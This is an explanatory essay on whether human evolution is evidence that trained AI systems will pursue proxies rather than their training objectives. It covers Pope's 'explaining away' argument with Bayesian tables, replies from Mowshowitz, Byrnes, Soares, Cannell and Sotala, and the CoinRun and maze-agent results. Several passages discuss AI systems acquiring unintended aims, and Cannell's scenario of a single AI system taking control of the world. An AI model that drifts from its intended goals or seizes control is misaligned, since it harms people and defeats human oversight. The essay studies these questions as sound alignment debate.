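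A bad comparison can also lead people to take the wrong precautions. Engineers who studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes might put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire. Pope accepts that fuel tanks need careful design, but thinks EVO-Inc.'s cars are the wrong ones to learn from. Similarly, an AI developer who took evolution as a guide might search for a hidden inner learner and overlook raters who reward flattery.

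### How much one case can show

The story is an extreme case of what statisticians call *explaining away*. When one cause would have produced an observation anyway, the observation gives less support to any other cause. We can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Let G be the hypothesis that optimizers in general tend to produce proxies, and let D be the observation that human wants departed from inclusive fitness. Suppose that G starts at even odds, and that D is certain if G is true. Let q be the probability that evolution's particular structure would have led to D even if G were false. Then:

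probability of G after observing D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × q) = 1 / (1 + q)

If evolution's structure alone made drift 95% likely, observing it raises the probability of G only from 50% to about 51%. If the structure made drift 50% likely, the result is about 67%. The table adds other starting points:

| Chance of drift from evolution's structure alone (q) | G starts at 10% | G starts at 50% | G starts at 90% |
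|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 51% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99% |

Pope described the disagreement over the jump in abilities similarly. Pope thinks Soares treats the jump as nearly impossible unless general factors cause such jumps, whereas Pope considers it nearly certain even without them.

In the first row, the human case changes nothing, so everyone keeps their starting probability. Someone who was at 90% because many aims can fit the same training signal stays at 90%. Giving evolution little weight is therefore not evidence that AI training is safe.

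To measure q directly, we would need many species shaped by two-level optimization and sparse feedback, in a world where optimizers had no general tendency to produce proxies. We have only one human species, so we have to estimate q from what we know about the mechanism. The estimate depends on what D means. If D means only that people don't value inclusive fitness as such, q should be close to 100%, because no ancestor had the concept. If D means that hardly anyone puts surviving grandchildren above everything else, the missing concept can't explain D, and q is probably lower.

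Earlier experiments give conflicting evidence about q. In simulations by Sorg and colleagues, a substitute reward helped when the learner couldn't plan far enough ahead. Ancestral humans certainly had that limitation, which suggests a high q. The fox breeders' success, despite two levels and sparse feedback, suggests a lower one. A better test would be to evolve learners that can represent the outer target, vary the number of levels and the amount of feedback separately, and count how often the learners come to pursue something else.

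There are also reasons to distrust a very high estimate. Pope calls the mismatch between human values and fitness easy to predict, but made the prediction after seeing the result. People often overrate how foreseeable an outcome was. Pope's explanation could also be wrong. One biology-minded critic disputes the view that human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve learning. Many animals pass on what they have learned through teaching or imitation. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. If animals could pass on learning long before humans existed, an increase in how much could be passed on may not explain the jump.

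The same kind of doubt can apply to an explanation of wants. If the explanation has an 80% chance of being right, in which case q is 95%, and a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case q is 30%, then the average q is 82%. Observing human drift then raises G from 50% to 55%. So even substantial doubt about the explanation doesn't make the human case strong evidence.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Pope's essay won a first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The prize prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to write a rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Mowshowitz objects that Pope's rule would exclude most arguments from comparable cases, because people often know why a past event happened, and the same mechanism seldom applies unchanged to the next case.

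Pope answered that most pairs of facts are irrelevant to each other. The pattern of dust on a pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear program. Pope grants that evolution and AI development share some causes, but argues that these play different roles in each. If reinforcement learners simply do what training rewarded, that would be fairly good news about AI. The same assumption predicts that modern people will behave unlike their ancestors, because they have learned from different experiences, so observing this difference gives no reason to abandon the assumption. Mowshowitz replied that differences between two cases usually make one less informative about the other without making it worthless. That is true in general, but how much information remains in this case depends on q.

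Mowshowitz also disputes the landmine story, arguing that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the world's best cars until recently, its hubcaps would be a good reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers. This is a good objection to the story, because all car makers have managers who could make similar mistakes. It is a weaker objection to Pope's argument, because natural selection has no managers and its results are not evidence of how careful an AI company will be.

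Mowshowitz's best argument is a hypothetical in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz writes that it would be crazy not to have different expectations about AI in that world. The history we observe must therefore be evidence too. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible, and that seeing it would break nearly all of Pope's models of how optimizers gain abilities.

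Bayes' rule shows that both can be right. With even odds on G and a q of 95%, the chance of observing no drift was only 2.5%. That observation would have lowered the probability of G from 50% to zero, because we assumed that drift is certain if G is true. Observing drift, which had a 97.5% chance, raises the probability of G by only 1.3 percentage points, enough to balance the small chance of that large fall. Human drift is therefore evidence, as Mowshowitz claims, but it is weak evidence if its absence would have been as surprising as Pope believes.

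They also disagree about how reassuring Pope's explanation is. If people's wants depend on how each new brain learns and what it experiences, then an AI system's values will presumably depend on the details of its training. Mowshowitz takes little comfort from this, because developers keep training more capable systems in new ways on new data. Pope was baffled by the complaint and asked where else a system's values could come from. But a developer who agrees with Pope on this may still not know which values a new training method will produce.

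In the same exchange, Mowshowitz accepted that if evolution's result was certain enough in advance, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it certain. Mowshowitz thinks people cite evolution because those mechanisms would not be obvious to most people without seeing the result.

### Proof and example

Some defenders of the comparison with evolution use it as an example rather than a proof. One participant in the debate distinguished two uses. The first is to infer that AI systems will depart from their training objectives because humans departed from fitness, and the participant agreed that this inference is weak on its own. The second is to show that optimizing for X need not produce something that wants X. The example draws attention to features of AI training that might have the same effect, and people can then study those features directly, without relying on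 evolution.

Explaining away weakens the second use much less, because an example can suggest a possibility even when it does little to change the probability of that possibility. One reply to the participant was that if the two processes share no relevant mechanism, people are comparing them only because somebody called both "optimization processes". Another critic worries that listeners will think they understand how AI works when they have only heard a vivid story about something else. CoinRun is now a better example for suggesting the bare possibility, since its agents were trained by gradient descent.

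Byrnes separated the claims that people tend to run together. Suppose a learning algorithm has a reward function X:

1. The trained model will not necessarily want X.
2. The trained model cannot possibly want X.
3. If nobody makes a particular effort to align it, the model will fail catastrophically to achieve X with some probability, which the speaker has to fill in.

Byrnes expects everyone to accept the first claim, with evolution as an example, and nearly everyone to reject the second, since there is probably someone who knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximize it. The dispute is about the third claim. Byrnes guessed that Soares would fill in a figure of perhaps 90% or more for advanced AI, but refuses to give one without knowing more about the learning algorithm. Byrnes also doubts that future algorithms will resemble human evolution closely enough for the comparison to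 help.

Soares similarly separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first is that people don't literally optimize for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things, which should be uncontroversial. The second, which Soares considers more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness. This second claim needs its own argument because it depends on what the AI would do with the rest of its objectives.

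Another response is to keep the analogy but replace evolution with a designer. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes that the analogy is not quite dead, because the absent designer Ev in Byrnes's story is more like a programmer than evolution is. Pope has objected to such rescues because programmers' reasons for choosing a training method have little in common with the causes of evolution's "choices". That objection applies to citing human history as evidence about programmers, but not to asking what a system might do during a long period without correction, which people can investigate without appealing to evolution.

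### Pope's weights

In an earlier essay, Pope estimated how much each kind of evidence should influence our expectations about how an AI's values will relate to its training objective:

| Source of evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| How people's values form during their lives | About 60% |
| How evolution shaped human values | About 4% |
| Everything else, including economics, politics, game theory and machine-learning results | About 36% |

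If we treat these weights as shares in an average, raising the estimate based on evolution from 0% to 100% would raise the average by only four percentage points. Pope called the figures "not very deeply considered", so their ranking matters more than their exact values.

Pope prefers human learning partly because it changes the brain directly, as gradient descent changes a network. There are also billions of people, whose inborn rewards and experiences differ, while the human species evolved only once. Researchers can observe and experiment on people who are learning now, but they know little about the exact selection pressures on human ancestors.

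This comparison suggests a closer relationship between training and values than evolution does. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without dogs, and Pope expects that to remain true if the person becomes much more powerful. But Pope doesn't claim that people pursue reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that maximally stimulated their reward circuitry if it also killed someone they loved. So in Pope's preferred comparison, as in evolution, learners don't adopt their training signal as an aim. It is more encouraging than the evolutionary comparison because the values these learners acquire are closely related to what rewarded them.

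Pope later learned more about how networks generalize and added a note saying that these weights had shifted "quite a lot" toward current machine-learning results.

### Whether there was a failure to explain

Everything so far assumes that human wants departed from what evolution selected for. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell denies that this was a failure, because humans are extraordinarily successful by evolution's own measure. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he scores humans above 10,000. Cannell judges the result by the whole species because selection works by trying many variants, and many individuals in every species leave no offspring. If intelligence usually led to disastrous drift, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier clever species that had stopped reproducing.

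Critics replied that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes, which doesn't necessarily increase the population. One critic imagined a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone, carriers included, as it spreads. Suppose couples without the gene raise 2.2 children when it is rare and 1.8 when nearly everyone has it, and carriers always raise 5% more than couples without it. That advantage keeps the gene spreading until everyone has it. Couples then raise 1.89 children, and the population shrinks by 5.5% per generation. Cannell answered that such a gene may eventually fail, because selection also acts on groups and species. The critic replied that nearly all selection happens within species. Any search would count as successful if people could pick an extreme result afterward and call it the target.

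Cannell and a critic continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023. The critic pointed out that technology helps people get almost anything they want, so a growing population is weak evidence that they want to spread their genes. Their choices are better evidence, since many couples who could raise more children avoid pregnancy and few men are eager to donate sperm. Cannell replied that choosing not to reproduce is no different in evolutionary terms from dying young. But the choice shows what the person is trying to do, which is what matters for the missing aim. Cannell's population figures are evidence about the broken proxy, and suggest that it hasn't yet harmed the species as a whole.

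The critic also conceded that it makes little sense to call people "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution has no plans for the long-run future. The critic proposed the term *selection-misalignment* for cases where a process selects for X but produces a planner that pursues Y. This version of the claim doesn't need evolution to have a goal, and it survives Cannell's objection.

Cannell's optimism about AI depends on there being many systems. A large population can do well on average even if most of its members have the wrong aims, as long as none of them can take over. Cannell compares a single AI system taking control to one medieval person conquering the world by magic, and gives only a 50–90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. Cannell calls this a high risk of doom, but thinks such a takeover is unlikely.

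Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* challenges a different part of the premise. In its example, a breeder of peppered moths likes light ones and lets them breed more often. Each copy of the gene variant for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, not fitness. Natural selection likewise favors particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them. Selection can also turn against a trait it once favored. When few bacteria make a certain poison and its antidote, selection favors making both because the poison kills off competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, the poison wastes energy and selection begins to remove it.

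According to Sotala, selection gave people desires for sex, children and looking after children, along with competing desires, and people still have all of them. Limiting family size isn't new, since foragers kept their families small and sometimes killed or neglected infants. Sotala concludes that human wants have been fairly stable, and that the wants of an AI trained consistently for one thing might be even more stable.

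One commenter answered that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The commenter also noted that some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, so most men give up a more than hundredfold increase in fitness. Sotala replied that ancestral environments had no sperm banks, so selection never favored donating to them. This explains why most men don't donate, but it also supports the original argument, since a man who wanted to spread his genes would donate even if selection had never favored it.

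Stable wants can also lead to very different actions. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, yet they recently led people to eradicate smallpox, which no ancestor could have attempted. Sotala agreed but thought ancient people would have understood the motive and might have cheered. In the end, Sotala accepted the weaker claim that a system's behavior may shift by some unknown amount in new circumstances, and rejected only the stronger claim that human history shows AI will by default go catastrophically wrong.

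Pope welcomed Sotala's essay and applied the same idea to AI. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces what the agent just did, so Pope advises looking at which actions training reinforced instead of asking what the agent's "true goal" is. By this standard, the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues behaved consistently when the cheese moved, because they kept going to the upper right corner, as training had reinforced. A reader asked what this view could ever get wrong, since any trait that persists can count as the one selection favored. The question matters in the maze case because, before the cheese moved, the agents' history fitted "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" equally well.
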